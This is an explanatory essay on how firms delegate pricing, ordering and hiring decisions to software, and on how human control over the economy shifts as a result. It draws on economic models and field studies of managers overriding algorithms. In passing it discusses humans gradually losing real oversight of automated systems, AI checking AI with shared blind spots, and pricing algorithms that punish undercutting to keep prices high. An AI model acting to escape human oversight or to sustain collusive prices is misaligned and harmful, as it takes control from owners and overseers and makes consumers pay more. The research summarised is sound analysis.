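# Automated decision systems in firms and markets, and who controls the economy when they decide

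## What automated decision systems do in a firm, and what economic control means

An automated decision system is software that makes or recommends a business decision. The term covers a stock program that follows one fixed rule and an AI agent that negotiates with suppliers by email. Firms use them to set prices, reorder goods, screen job applicants, approve loans and trade securities, and, in a few experiments, to run a whole business. These systems raise practical questions about how well they decide and who is responsible for their mistakes. They also raise the larger question of how much control people keep over an economy as people make fewer and fewer of its decisions.

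### One order of milk

A small supermarket has to decide every evening how many cartons of milk to order for the morning. It runs out by noon if it orders too few and pours some away if it orders too many.

The manager can decide by herself. She looks at the shelf, remembers that the school next door is closed tomorrow, and orders 80 cartons. Software can instead recommend an order by showing the number 100 on her screen, and it orders nothing until she accepts that number or types another. It can also act unless she objects, sending the order for 100 cartons at six o'clock if she has not changed it by then. Or it can act alone, and she learns of the order from the delivery, or from a log if she reads it.

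The manager can stop the order whether the software only recommends it or will place it unless she objects, but the results differ when she does nothing. If she is at home with the flu, the shop goes without milk in the first case, and the software buys 100 cartons in the second.

Engineers have long graded automation in steps like these. Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely, as *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts. A later ten-level scale, in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, includes a level at which the operator has only a limited time to veto. Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes five levels, each named after the user's role. At the highest level, the user is an "observer", who can read the activity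 logs and press an emergency off switch but cannot otherwise intervene.

A manager delegates a decision when she gives a person or a system the power to make it on her behalf, for example by letting software send the milk order. Delegation usually comes with limits, such as a maximum of 150 cartons a day. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) lists restocking among the tasks that firms can hand to an agent while people set the limits and supervise. The paper also separates authority (which decisions a system may make) from autonomy (how independently it makes them). A program with the authority to order milk by itself may still stop every evening to ask for approval.

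An override is a human decision that replaces what the system recommended or was about to do. The manager overrides the system when she changes the recommended 100 to 80, or cancels the order at five to six, before the software places it. Once the software acts alone, she can no longer override individual orders. She can only change the settings for tomorrow or switch the system off.

### Formal and real authority

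The person who signs the milk order may not control it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a boss who knows little about a proposal does best to approve it, because her own uninformed choice might be worse. The subordinate who has the information then holds real authority without formal authority.

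Suppose the supermarket carries 3,000 products. Spending ten seconds on each recommended order would take the manager more than eight hours, so she looks closely at perhaps a dozen and accepts the whole list. Although she formally approved 3,000 orders that evening, in effect she decided only about a dozen of them, and the software determined the rest.

A reorder program is only partly comparable to the human subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model, who has private interests such as perks or a career. The program has the objective that somebody gave it, so some of the real authority belongs to whoever chose its data, cost figures and limits. That may be the manager, but is more likely to be head office or the company that sold the program.

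According to *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even when managers give final approval. If a screen offers 95, 100 or 105 cartons, the manager is unlikely to order 80, despite being free to type it in. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams, offers a test that works equally well in a shop: approval has substance only if the person approving can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and actually override the system.

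By that test, automating more decisions can leave a manager with more control. Suppose the software sends 2,990 routine orders by itself and holds ten unusual ones for her, with the reasons and a few minutes to think about each. She may well control more of what matters than she did when she was approving 3,000 recommendations with little thought. Her formal role limits how much control she can have, but how much she uses depends on her time and information.

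### How the software arrives at a number

The simplest systems follow fixed rules, such as ordering 100 cartons when fewer than 40 remain. Someone wrote the rule, and anyone can read it and predict what it will do. The rule doesn't account for the closed school unless someone adds it.

Other systems combine a forecast with optimisation. A statistical model, nowadays often a machine-learning one, estimates how likely each level of sales is tomorrow, and a separate calculation picks the order with the highest expected profit. Textbooks call the basic version the newsvendor problem. Write c_u for the cost of being one carton short and c_o for the cost of having one carton too many. The best quantity Q is the one at which

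P(demand ≤ Q) = c_u / (c_u + c_o).

Say a carton costs the shop $0.80 and sells for $1.20, and that leftover milk is worthless. Being one carton short loses $0.40 of profit and having one too many loses $0.80, so the ratio is one third. If the forecast is a bell curve around 100 cartons with a standard deviation of 20, the shop should order 91. Now suppose the owner believes that a customer who finds no milk costs the shop another $1.20 in lost goodwill. The ratio rises to two thirds and the order to 109. The forecast and the software are the same, and the extra 18 cartons come from one cost figure that a person typed in. Much of the control over such a system lies in figures like that one, which few people in the shop ever see.

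Reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards by trial and error, needs neither a written rule nor a separate forecast. The developer specifies a reward, such as the day's profit on milk. The program tries different order sizes, records what each earned and in what circumstances, and shifts towards those that earned more, while occasionally trying others in case they do better. Because trial orders in a real shop can waste milk, developers often train the program in a simulation first. The result is a policy that no person wrote, and the manager may not be able to tell from reading it why it orders 109 on a Tuesday.

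AI agents, which usually run on a language model, pursue a goal by taking actions with tools such as email, a browser or a bank account. An agent told to keep the shop stocked with milk could read a dairy's message about a strike, check the school calendar, write to a second dairy and place the order. Trumpler and colleagues explain that older supply-chain agents depended on hand-written rules and structured data, whereas newer ones can split a broad goal into tasks and revise the plan as they go. Their example from industry is Pactum AI, whose software automates many of the supplier negotiations of large firms like Walmart. An agent is useful because it can do many things, but this also makes it harder to constrain. It can agree to the wrong contract as well as order the wrong number of cartons, which is the only mistake a fixed rule can make.

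How a system reaches its answer is a poor guide to who makes the final decision. A firm may let a fixed rule order milk for years without anyone checking, and may allow a sophisticated agent only to write drafts. Systems also combine methods, as when an agent runs a forecasting model and reports its forecast.

### Economic control and its five channels

Allocation means who gets which goods, work, credit or capital, and on what terms. Economic control is the ability to change that allocation. One shop's milk order for one evening barely affects allocation, but the orders of thousands of shops together determine which dairies grow and which close. People exercise economic control through ownership, management, work, consumption and law, and a decision delegated to an automated system can affect each of these differently.

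Owners keep their control as long as they can see what a system aims at and can replace it. They lose some when nobody on the board understands the system's objective well enough to question it. Decades before AI agents, Aghion and Tirole already thought it commonplace that shareholders have limited control over their boards, which top executives may in turn dominate. Managers who delegate decisions to a system keep control if they set its limits and have time to override it, but their control weakens if they only sign off on what it decides.

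Workers have influence because firms need them. They can bargain, quit, or quietly refuse to carry out a foolish instruction. Software that does the job removes that leverage, but software that informs a worker and leaves the decision to them may add to it. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) points out that automation could also change how national income is divided between labour and capital.

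Consumers influence what firms produce by what they buy. Software that reorders stock preserves this influence because it responds to sales, perhaps faster than a manager would. The influence weakens if software also buys on consumers' behalf, or if it shows each customer a different price and nobody can compare prices. Lawmakers can require that a person make a decision, forbid the decision or attach liability to it. Delegating a decision to software weakens legal control when no one can establish how the decision was made, and strengthens it when the system keeps a better record than a manager's memory.

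When one channel of control weakens, the others can still work. If a manager loses real authority over milk, the owner, customers and food-safety law still influence what happens. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation. It is troubling because several of these channels would weaken together.

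### What adoption figures count

The newest official American figures come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. In early December 2026, 25.0% of establishments said they had, and 28.2% expected to be using AI within six months, according to the Goldman Sachs summary reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Among computing and publishing firms, the share using AI was above 60%. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six survey rounds up to early October and found that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four.

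A change in the survey question makes the series look steeper than it is. The figure rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). The U.S. Census Bureau then stopped asking about AI in "producing goods or services" and asked about "any of its business functions", and the figure jumped to about 18%. Figures since then are more comparable, and they rose from between 17% and 20% in the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) to 25.0% in December. However, the wording changed again on 19 October 2026 because of an executive order. The question now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", and its examples include forecasting and pricing. Willison wondered whether the new language would affect the answers, and it may have moved the latest readings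 a little.

Other measures are far higher. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. That figure is based on customers of the payments company Ramp, and Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) puts it at 55.9%. Benaich also cites a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular AI use somewhere in their organisation, but 36% of those respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI.

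None of these figures measures the share of decisions that software makes, and they could overstate or understate it. A firm counts as a user even if one employee only has a chatbot polish an advertisement. Much of the use is similar. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which used a Census supplement from the winter of 2025–26, found that writing and editing was the most common task for generative AI, at 85%. Some 57% of firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, and 66% used it only to augment tasks that people still did. Distribution, production and sourcing, where a milk order belongs, were among the functions where AI was least common. The response rate was around 10%, so the exact percentages deserve little trust. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported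 no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

The Census Bureau's count of firms that use AI can also miss automated decisions. A supermarket chain that reorders every product every night by fixed rules can truthfully report that it uses no AI. Counting firms also gives a corner shop the same weight as a national chain. When *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weights firms by employment, the share using AI rises from 18% to 32%, and a large firm's decisions may matter even more than its share of jobs suggests.

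A real measure would have to count decisions, weight them by the money or people they affect, and record how often a human changed the result. If software places all 3,000 of the supermarket's daily orders and the owner alone decides whether to open a second branch, software makes nearly all the decisions but perhaps not the most important one. The Census question does not distinguish between AI that recommends and AI that acts, and researchers have seldom studied the difference. Espinal Maya (2026), in *From Automation to Augmentation*, reviewed 120 papers on human-centred workplaces and found only 14 with direct evidence on who has the authority to decide.

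## Why firms hand decisions to software

The most obvious reason to let software decide is that it costs less than a person and works through the night. That doesn't explain why some firms keep a manager to approve orders she hardly reads, or why an owner can have good reason to want a delegate who cares about something other than profit. Economists have models for these cases, but they wrote several of them with human subordinates in mind, and the conclusions can change when the subordinate is a program.

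### A boss with too little time

Aghion and Tirole model a principal, who has the right to decide, and an agent, who looks for projects on her behalf. There are at least three possible projects, and they all look alike at first. The best project for the principal may or may not be the best one for the agent. At least one project is so bad that neither would choose blindly. The principal has probability E of learning what the projects are worth, and the agent has probability e. Each can raise that probability by putting in more effort.

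If the principal knows the projects, she picks her favourite, whatever the agent recommends. If only the agent knows them, she approves his favourite, which in this model is still better for her than no project. The agent's real authority is therefore the probability that he knows and she doesn't:

(1 − E) × e.

Suppose the agent is well informed, with e = 0.9. A principal with time to investigate might have E = 0.6, which gives the agent real authority over 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 of decisions. If she then takes on ten more departments and her E falls to 0.1, the agent has real authority over 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of decisions, though her right to overrule him has not changed.

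Her inattention may still be sensible. Suppose her favourite project earns her $100 and his earns her $80 on average. Her expected profit, before counting the cost of her time, falls from $88.80 to $74.80 per decision. If she can earn more than $14 with the time she saves on each decision, she is better off checking less.

A further benefit with a human agent is that he works harder to find projects when his boss is less likely to overrule him, so e rises as E falls. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm does best when its bosses have somewhat too many subordinates, because an overloaded boss can't interfere much, whereas a mere promise not to interfere would not be believable. Formally giving the decision away encourages the agent even more, but the boss loses control. In the model, she gives away decisions that matter little to her or on which she trusts the agent, and keeps those she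 already knows well. Urgency also shifts real authority to the agent, because if a product will soon be obsolete, she looks at the proposal briefly and approves it.

The argument that overloading a boss encourages initiative in her subordinates doesn't apply to a reorder program, which forecasts milk sales equally well whether or not anyone reads its recommendations. The only remaining benefit is the time she saves, which can be considerable because one manager can nominally supervise far more programs than people.

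The case for approving recommendations without checking them also rests on two assumptions that software can violate. The first is that the agent's preferred project never seriously harms the principal. If some projects he likes would lose her money, Aghion and Tirole note, she can refuse to approve anything until he shows her evidence that his proposal is not one of them. The second is that the agent admits when he knows nothing. In the model, an uninformed agent recommends doing nothing, whereas a forecasting program will usually produce a number for tomorrow's milk order even if its data don't include the school closure. If such mistakes are frequent and expensive, a manager with no time to investigate does better to cap the order than to accept the program's number.

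### Keeping the human attentive

Most firms want someone to catch the software's mistakes. As the software improves, checking its decisions makes a difference less often, so that person checks less carefully.

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt the same model to a firm with an AI and a human employee. The AI has the same objective as the firm and, with probability E, identifies the firm's best option without effort. The employee has his own preferences and must work to learn about the options. If the AI has the final say, the employee's work affects the result only when the AI fails to identify the best option, so he does less of it as the AI improves. The paper compares this to falling asleep at the wheel. He works harder if he has the final say, though even then he can rely on a good AI if he doesn't learn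 enough himself.

To apply their formulas, suppose the best choice earns the firm $100 and the employee's favourite earns it $90. The employee's cost of effort rises with the square of his effort, and is scaled so that he always learns the options when there is no AI. The AI makes the final decision.

| AI knows the best choice | Employee learns the options | Firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
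| 0% of the time (no AI) | 100% of the time | $90.00 |
| 25% | 75% | $75.60 |
| 50% | 50% | $72.50 |
| 75% | 25% | $80.60 |
| 90% | 10% | $90.90 |
| 100% | 0% | $100.00 |

An AI that can identify the right answer half the time costs this firm $17.50 per decision compared with having no AI, because the employee stops working out the answer when the AI can't. The firm gains only if the AI can identify the right answer more than about 89% of the time, or 90% if the employee has the final say.

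So a firm may rationally choose a less reliable AI than it could have, or none. Athey and colleagues also describe an "antagonistic" AI, which the firm biases towards choices the employee dislikes so that he works harder to make its recommendation unnecessary. These results hold only if the employee's effort responds strongly to the AI's quality and his interests are reasonably close to the firm's. If he would have chosen badly anyway, or works about as hard whatever the AI does, the firm always benefits from a better AI.

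The model also leaves out pay. The firm can reassign authority but can't pay the employee to stay attentive. If it could do that cheaply, it would have no reason to hold back a better AI, but doing it cheaply is difficult. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) describes a 2025 result by Bastani and Cachon that under some payment schemes, the cost of keeping people attentive grows rapidly as the AI gets more accurate. Suppose a clerk earns a bonus for each correct order and would give up $0.50 to avoid checking one. If the AI gets one order in ten wrong and checking catches every error, checking raises his chance of the bonus by ten percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $5. If the AI gets one in a hundred wrong, the bonus must be at least $50, and the firm pays it on nearly every order. One way around this is to plant known mistakes among the AI's recommendations, which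 keeps the clerk's chance of finding an error from falling to almost nothing.

People may also accept advice that they could improve on. In the model of *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a person accepts the AI's answer when

P(AI is right) > P(she is right) − (cost of thinking) / (value to her of being right rather than wrong).

If a manager would be right 80% of the time on her own, thinking costs her $2 and being right is worth $20, she accepts any AI that is right more than 70% of the time. An AI that is right less than 80% of the time makes her less accurate, but accepting it is still rational because she avoids the cost of thinking. If being right is worth $100, the threshold rises to 78%. How often real managers override software is a separate, empirical question.

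*Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (2025) gives another reason a firm may want an imperfect AI. It models workers who act in sequence, each of whom sees whether the previous one made an effort. An early worker has less reason to work if an AI later in the sequence will do its part regardless, so the firm may prefer an AI that sometimes doesn't. If the firm can program the AI to work only when its predecessor did, the best place for it is last in the sequence.

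### Choosing a delegate to influence a rival

In all these models, any difference between the delegate's goal and the owner's hurts the owner, but when firms compete, the difference can help. Thomas Schelling saw in 1960 that committing to a goal other than profit could be valuable, and John Vickers applied the idea to firms in 1985. Fershtman and Judd worked out which incentives competing owners would give their managers in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987).

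Suppose two dairies sell identical milk in one town. Each decides how many crates to produce, and the price per crate in dollars is 20 minus the total number of crates. A crate costs $10 to produce. An owner can run her dairy herself and maximise profit, or hire a manager and reward him partly for sales revenue. A manager who maximises 75% profit plus 25% revenue acts as if a crate cost $7.50, so he produces more than the owner would.

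| Owners who delegate | Crates from each dairy | Price | Profit of each | Consumers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.33 and 3.33 | $13.33 | $11.10 and $11.10 | $22.20 |
| One | 5 and 2.5 | $12.50 | $12.50 and $6.25 | $28.10 |
| Both | 4 and 4 | $12.00 | $8 and $8 | $32.00 |

Consumers' gain here is the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay.

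If one owner hires the sales-minded manager, her rival expects the manager to produce 5 crates of milk and cuts production to 2.5. The owner couldn't get the same result by announcing that she will produce 5 crates herself, because the rival knows that after such a cut, her most profitable output would be 3.75. The manager's threat is credible because the manager wants to produce 5.

Each owner earns more by delegating, whether or not the other does, so both delegate. In equilibrium, each manager's goal gives 80% weight to profit and 20% to revenue. Each owner then earns $8, less than the $11.10 each would have earned if neither had delegated. Consumers gain more than the dairies lose.

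Competition in prices reverses the result. Suppose the dairies sell different brands, each sells 10 − 2 × (its own price) + (its rival's price) crates, and a crate costs $1. If both owners maximise profit, the price is $4 and each earns $18. That $4 is the competitive price, which rival firms reach when each maximises its own profit in a single round. But an owner who commits to a higher price can expect her rival to raise his too. She therefore rewards her manager in a way that discourages sales, so that he prices as if a crate cost about $1.41. When both owners do this, the price rises to $4.27 and each earns about $18.70. Both dairies gain and consumers lose, even though the dairies have made no agreement. Sklivas (1987) also found that delegation makes competition in quantities fiercer and competition in prices softer.

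A manager's contract influences a rival only if the rival knows about it. A secret contract can't change what the rival expects, and neither can one that the owner can quietly rewrite. Fershtman and Judd assume that managers know each other's incentives, reasoning that contracts last a long time and repeated competition would reveal them. The effect fades as the number of firms grows, and it is absent in a monopoly because there is no rival to influence. Fershtman and Judd's quantity result also requires some uncertainty about demand or costs. Without it, both owners could order their managers to produce fixed amounts and return to the more profitable outcome in the first row.

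Evidence from executive pay is mixed. Aggarwal and Samwick (1996), in *Executive Compensation, Strategic Competition, and Relative Performance Evaluation*, argue that the need to soften competition helps explain why shareholders rarely give executives very strong incentives. Chopin, in *Executive compensation in oligopolies*, estimated how sales and profits affected managers' pay and did not confirm the predictions. At most firms, managers earned more when profits rose.

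### When the delegate is an algorithm

Writing an unusual goal into a program is easier for an owner than finding a manager and designing his bonus. The program will also keep following that goal, whereas a manager might become cautious or change jobs. But the owner can change the program's settings overnight without telling anyone, which makes them a poor commitment. Rivals can learn how a program behaves by watching its prices, but they can't be sure it will behave the same way tomorrow. So software strengthens strategic delegation only where changing it is slow, expensive or visible.

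*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reasons that people would probably be more willing to use a pricing algorithm if they could override it, but that their overrides may bring down the high prices it would otherwise have maintained.

Owners can also give their software false information. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies users whose learning programs compete repeatedly, as in online advertising auctions, and shows that these users generally have an incentive to misreport their own parameters to their programs. An advertiser might, for example, tell its bidding program that a click is worth less than it really is. This is strategic delegation with a false input in place of a sales bonus, so a program can work exactly as designed and still not pursue its owner's stated goal.

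Even how fast a program learns can be a strategic choice. In *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026) model two firms that each charge a high or a low price. In their example, each firm earns 8 if both prices are high and loses 1 if both are low. If the prices differ, the low-priced firm earns 9 and the other loses 3. Each firm does better with a low price whatever the other charges, and the programs gradually learn to charge it. Even so, a firm may not want its program to learn as fast as possible.

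Cutting its price gains a firm only 1 when its rival's price is high, but 2 when its rival's price is low. If one program cuts its price quickly, the other gains more by following and does so sooner, which ends the profitable period for both. If each firm starts with a 90% chance of charging the high price and the rival's learning speed is fixed at 1, a firm's best learning speed is about 0.91. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that for a range of such payoffs both firms settle on moderate speeds, so prices still reach the competitive level but take longer to do so.

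The slow-learning result reverses if undercutting gains more against a high-priced rival than against a low-priced one. Each firm then always wants its program to learn faster. The result also assumes two firms that choose their learning speeds once and stick to them. It would weaken if either firm could secretly speed up its program halfway through.

### Moving decisions to headquarters

Handing decisions to software can also take them away from people lower down in a firm. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people on the spot and much of it can't be passed on. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask what happens to that argument when AI can collect and process that knowledge.

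The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. Each party can put in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. A manager who owns her café puts in more, because she would keep the benefit even if she fell out with headquarters. If headquarters owns both cafés, it can coordinate them.

Let m be the factor by which coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and let s be the share of the uncoordinated return that she could earn without headquarters. Central ownership is certain to be more efficient if

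m > 1 + 3s.

With s = 0.2, the condition holds if coordination raises the return by more than 60%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership can also win with smaller gains.

Hayek's objection rests on knowledge that stays in the manager's head. Headquarters can own the ovens, but they are useless to it without her knowledge of local tastes, so it does better to let her own them. AI changes this if it can turn her knowledge into data, for instance by predicting demand from till receipts. Headquarters can then have both the ovens and the knowledge, and the formula applies again.

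Headquarters must still be able to use all that data. Suppose a chain has 100 cafés, but headquarters can process information from only ten. In the model, with s = 0.2, central ownership is guaranteed an advantage only if coordination multiplies returns about twelvefold. If AI lets headquarters process information from all 100 cafés, a increase in returns of a little over 20% is enough to guarantee that advantage.

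Some retailers centralised in this way long before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. Co-founder Debbi Fields said the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central category managers decided what each store would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also note that the four largest firms' share of American retail rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. This fits their prediction but is weak evidence for it, because large chains can grow for many reasons and the figure doesn't show who makes decisions inside them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave it to future research to test whether firms that adopt AI centralise.

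Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give reasons why decisions might stay local. Some knowledge is hard to turn into data, such as what a cook notices by taste or how to handle a very rare situation. Some decisions can't wait for a reply from the centre. Laws may require a human on the spot, and customers may want one. A café manager who can see headquarters' forecasts may also need headquarters less. They expect most of these limits to shrink, but they are writing about an AI that can do all the cognitive work people can do.

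Their measure of what headquarters can process includes its software, but the people there have no more hours than before. If three people at headquarters now approve menus that a hundred café managers used to choose for themselves, those three probably can't study most of the menus closely. Aghion and Tirole's E, the probability that the person with formal authority learns enough to judge the options, is likely to be very low for them. Headquarters has gained formal authority over the menus, but much of the real authority may have moved to the program.

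### When checking costs more than doing

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the scarce resource is the human time needed to check work. It compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying that it was done properly. Computing power and accumulated data quickly lower the cost of automation, while human time and experience limit how fast the cost of verification can fall. The gap between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens.

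A firm might not check an AI agent's work if others bear part of the cost of its mistakes. Suppose an agent drafts a supplier contract for $1, and a lawyer needs an hour, at $200, to review it. One contract in a hundred contains a mistake that costs $30,000, which the lawyer would always find. The firm would bear $10,000 of that loss, and its suppliers and customers would bear the rest. Checking would save the firm $100 on average, less than the lawyer's fee, so it doesn't check. But checking would save everyone together $300, which is more than the fee. Catalini and colleagues use the term "runaway risk zone" for tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, and they expect competition to push firms into it. Tasks that are also cheap to verify are safe to automate. This helps explain why the first popular uses of AI were chat, images and short pieces of code, which people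 can judge in seconds.

They also expect fewer people to be able to check the systems' work competently. People become experts partly by doing routine work, so a firm that automates its junior jobs trains fewer of the senior staff it will later need. Meanwhile, existing experts record their knowledge as training data for the systems that replace them. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, codifying knowledge in this way lets headquarters take over local decisions.

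The argument depends on checking staying expensive, and the expense varies a lot between decisions. A shop finds out within a day whether it ordered too much milk, but it may take years to learn that it hired the wrong person. A firm can also reduce the expense by reviewing a random sample of contracts instead of every one, or by keeping records that make each review quicker. If the law made the firm in the example pay the full $30,000, checking would be worth $300 to the firm, so it would hire the lawyer.

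Firms can also have one AI check another, though Catalini and colleagues warn that this may create false confidence. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 2% of contracts, and the firm expects a second system to catch nine in ten of them. If the second system is equally good at spotting every kind of mistake the first one makes, only 0.2% of contracts go out with a serious mistake. If the two systems share blind spots, the rate stays close to 2%, while the firm believes it is 0.2%.

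## What managers do when software recommends or decides

A manager who overrides software may correct the software's mistake or introduce a new one. Several studies measure which is more common by comparing results when managers follow the software with results when they overrule it. Most of these studies took place in hiring, retail and hotels, where the software forecasts demand or scores applicants, and none of the software studied is an AI agent.

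### Overruling a hiring test

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test graded each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could still hire a yellow applicant while a green one was available. After the firms introduced the test, new employees stayed about 15% longer, which saves hiring and training costs in jobs that people tend to leave quickly.

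Among managers with similar applicants, those who overruled the hiring test more often hired people who left sooner. If they had overruled it because they noticed things it missed, their hires should have done at least as well as other managers' hires. Hoffman, Kahn and Li conclude that firms could hire better by giving managers less discretion. But the firms didn't decide at random which managers could overrule the test, so part of the gap may come from differences between workplaces that the data don't record. Managers may also value things in a new employee other than how long they stay.

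### Experiments at retailers

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a car parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool's stock decisions. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but they increased profits on products in the growth stage and reduced them on mature and declining ones. One plausible reason is that a new part has little sales history for a tool to learn from, while a merchant may know which car models will soon start needing repairs. If so, the retailer would do best to let merchants override the tool only for newer parts.

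*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two larger experiments at Zalando, an online fashion retailer that employed three of the paper's four authors. Zalando's software chooses a discount from 0% to 70% for each product in each country, and the resulting price takes effect unless a manager replaces it. Managers' prices accounted for about 7% of daily price observations, 15% of revenue and 7% of profit. Managers could only lower prices and often stepped in when a product was selling poorly, so the low profit relative to revenue doesn't show that they chose badly.

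These managers specialise in a category such as men's outdoor sportswear, and they may spot a trend before it appears in the sales data. But they always propose the same discount in every country, even though demand differs between countries and the software can account for that.

Huelden and colleagues ran an experiment at Zalando that covered 32,000 products in 12 countries. The company already had a way to predict how a manager's price would affect the profit margin compared with the software's price. The researchers used it to identify the overrides likely to do worst, then blocked them for a random group of products. Profits rose on average, and rose most where the override's predicted effect was worst.

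The other experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked overrides whether or not they looked promising. Revenue fell, but profit didn't change significantly. Overrides that the software predicted would do well increased profit. Again, blocking those it predicted would do badly seemed to help, but the effect was not statistically significant, perhaps because this group of products was smaller.

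Huelden and colleagues suggest that firms could block only the overrides that are predicted to do poorly. This may well be profitable, but managers would no longer have the final say, because they could overrule the software only when a software prediction favoured their price. If that prediction is based on the same sales data as the original price, an override could be blocked precisely because it reflects something the manager knows that isn't in the data.

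Managers may also leave their discretion unused. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* describes a field experiment in which a pharmacy chain gave local managers authority over prices. The managers began to use it only after two months, and then tended to raise the prices of drugs that were already expensive.

### Hotel managers who rarely changed a price

In *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023) studied nine family-run hotels, each with about 50 rooms, that bought price recommendations from a specialist company. The data contain almost 6 million daily observations over about 14 months. If the manager did nothing, the old price stayed, which is the reverse of the default at Zalando.

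The managers usually left the price alone when the recommendation changed. The recommendation for a given room and arrival date changed about once a week, but managers changed the price only about once in five weeks. When they did, they copied the recommendation exactly about two thirds of the time. The share was about 84% for rooms whose price had matched the recommendation after the previous change.

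These managers copied large recommended price changes more often than small ones. When the recommended price had moved by more than 10%, they copied it 95% of the time. Garcia and colleagues attribute this to managers' limited attention. A large change is worth acting on even on a busy day, but the manager then has time only to accept it, which takes one click. To set a different price, she has to open other screens and type it in.

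This gives the software company a reason to exaggerate. It advertises how much its clients' revenues grow, so it wants managers to update prices more often, and larger recommended changes get more attention. Managers seem to expect some exaggeration. When they typed in their own price, they moved it by only about 0.72% for every 1% change in the recommendation. Garcia and colleagues had no access to the algorithm, but they estimate from the managers' behaviour that it exaggerated by about 20% on average, and by between 5% and 50% at individual hotels. With 20% exaggeration, if the software's information supported a 10% price rise, it would typically recommend 12%, and a manager who copied that would charge slightly too much.

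They also estimate how much the hotels lost by charging the wrong price. The managers' decisions reduced the expected loss by only 1% to 2% compared with never changing prices, while letting the software set prices directly would have reduced it by 4% to 36%, depending on the hotel. About 80% of that gain would have come from changing prices more often, and the rest from ending the exaggeration and saving the managers' effort. These are model estimates, because none of the hotels let the software set its prices. They suggest that the main problem was that managers seldom took the time to use the very precise information available to them, rather than poor judgement.

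Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied how managers at the fashion chain Zara responded to recommended markdowns during clearance sales. According to Garcia and colleagues' summary of the study, the number of prices a manager had to set was a key factor in whether she followed the recommendations.

### What acceptance rates leave out

The hotel figures show how much an acceptance rate depends on what is counted. When managers changed a price, they copied the recommendation 84% of the time. But if the recommendation changed five times for every price change, they adopted only about one in six of the recommended changes. A supplier could quote the higher figure to show that clients value its product, or the lower one to show that the same clients think for themselves.

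The best-known acceptance rates, those for rents, have the same problem. Tenants who sued RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords, allege that landlords accepted 80% to 90% of its recommendations. Independent researchers did not produce this figure. Even if it is accurate, its meaning depends on whether it counts units, leases or days, and on how it counts landlords who leave the rent unchanged. It also doesn't show whether landlords reviewed the recommendations before accepting them.

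Whether managers follow a pricing algorithm's recommendations matters to customers as well as to the firm. In the laboratory experiment in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, some participants acting as sellers could adopt an algorithm that recommended a high price of 4 while sellers cooperated and a low price of 1 to punish anyone who had undercut the others. If everyone had followed it, prices would have stayed high. Many adopted the algorithm and then overrode it. They followed the recommendation to charge 4 between 50% and 79% of the time, and the recommendation to charge 1 less often.

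A punishment should have lasted about one round before everyone returned to the high price, but the overrides prolonged it. Prices ended up lower than in markets where sellers had no algorithm. The overrides hurt sellers and helped buyers. The studies at Zalando, the car-parts retailer and the hotels measured only how overrides affected the firm, so an override that cost the firm money wasn't necessarily bad for customers.

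### How carefully people check

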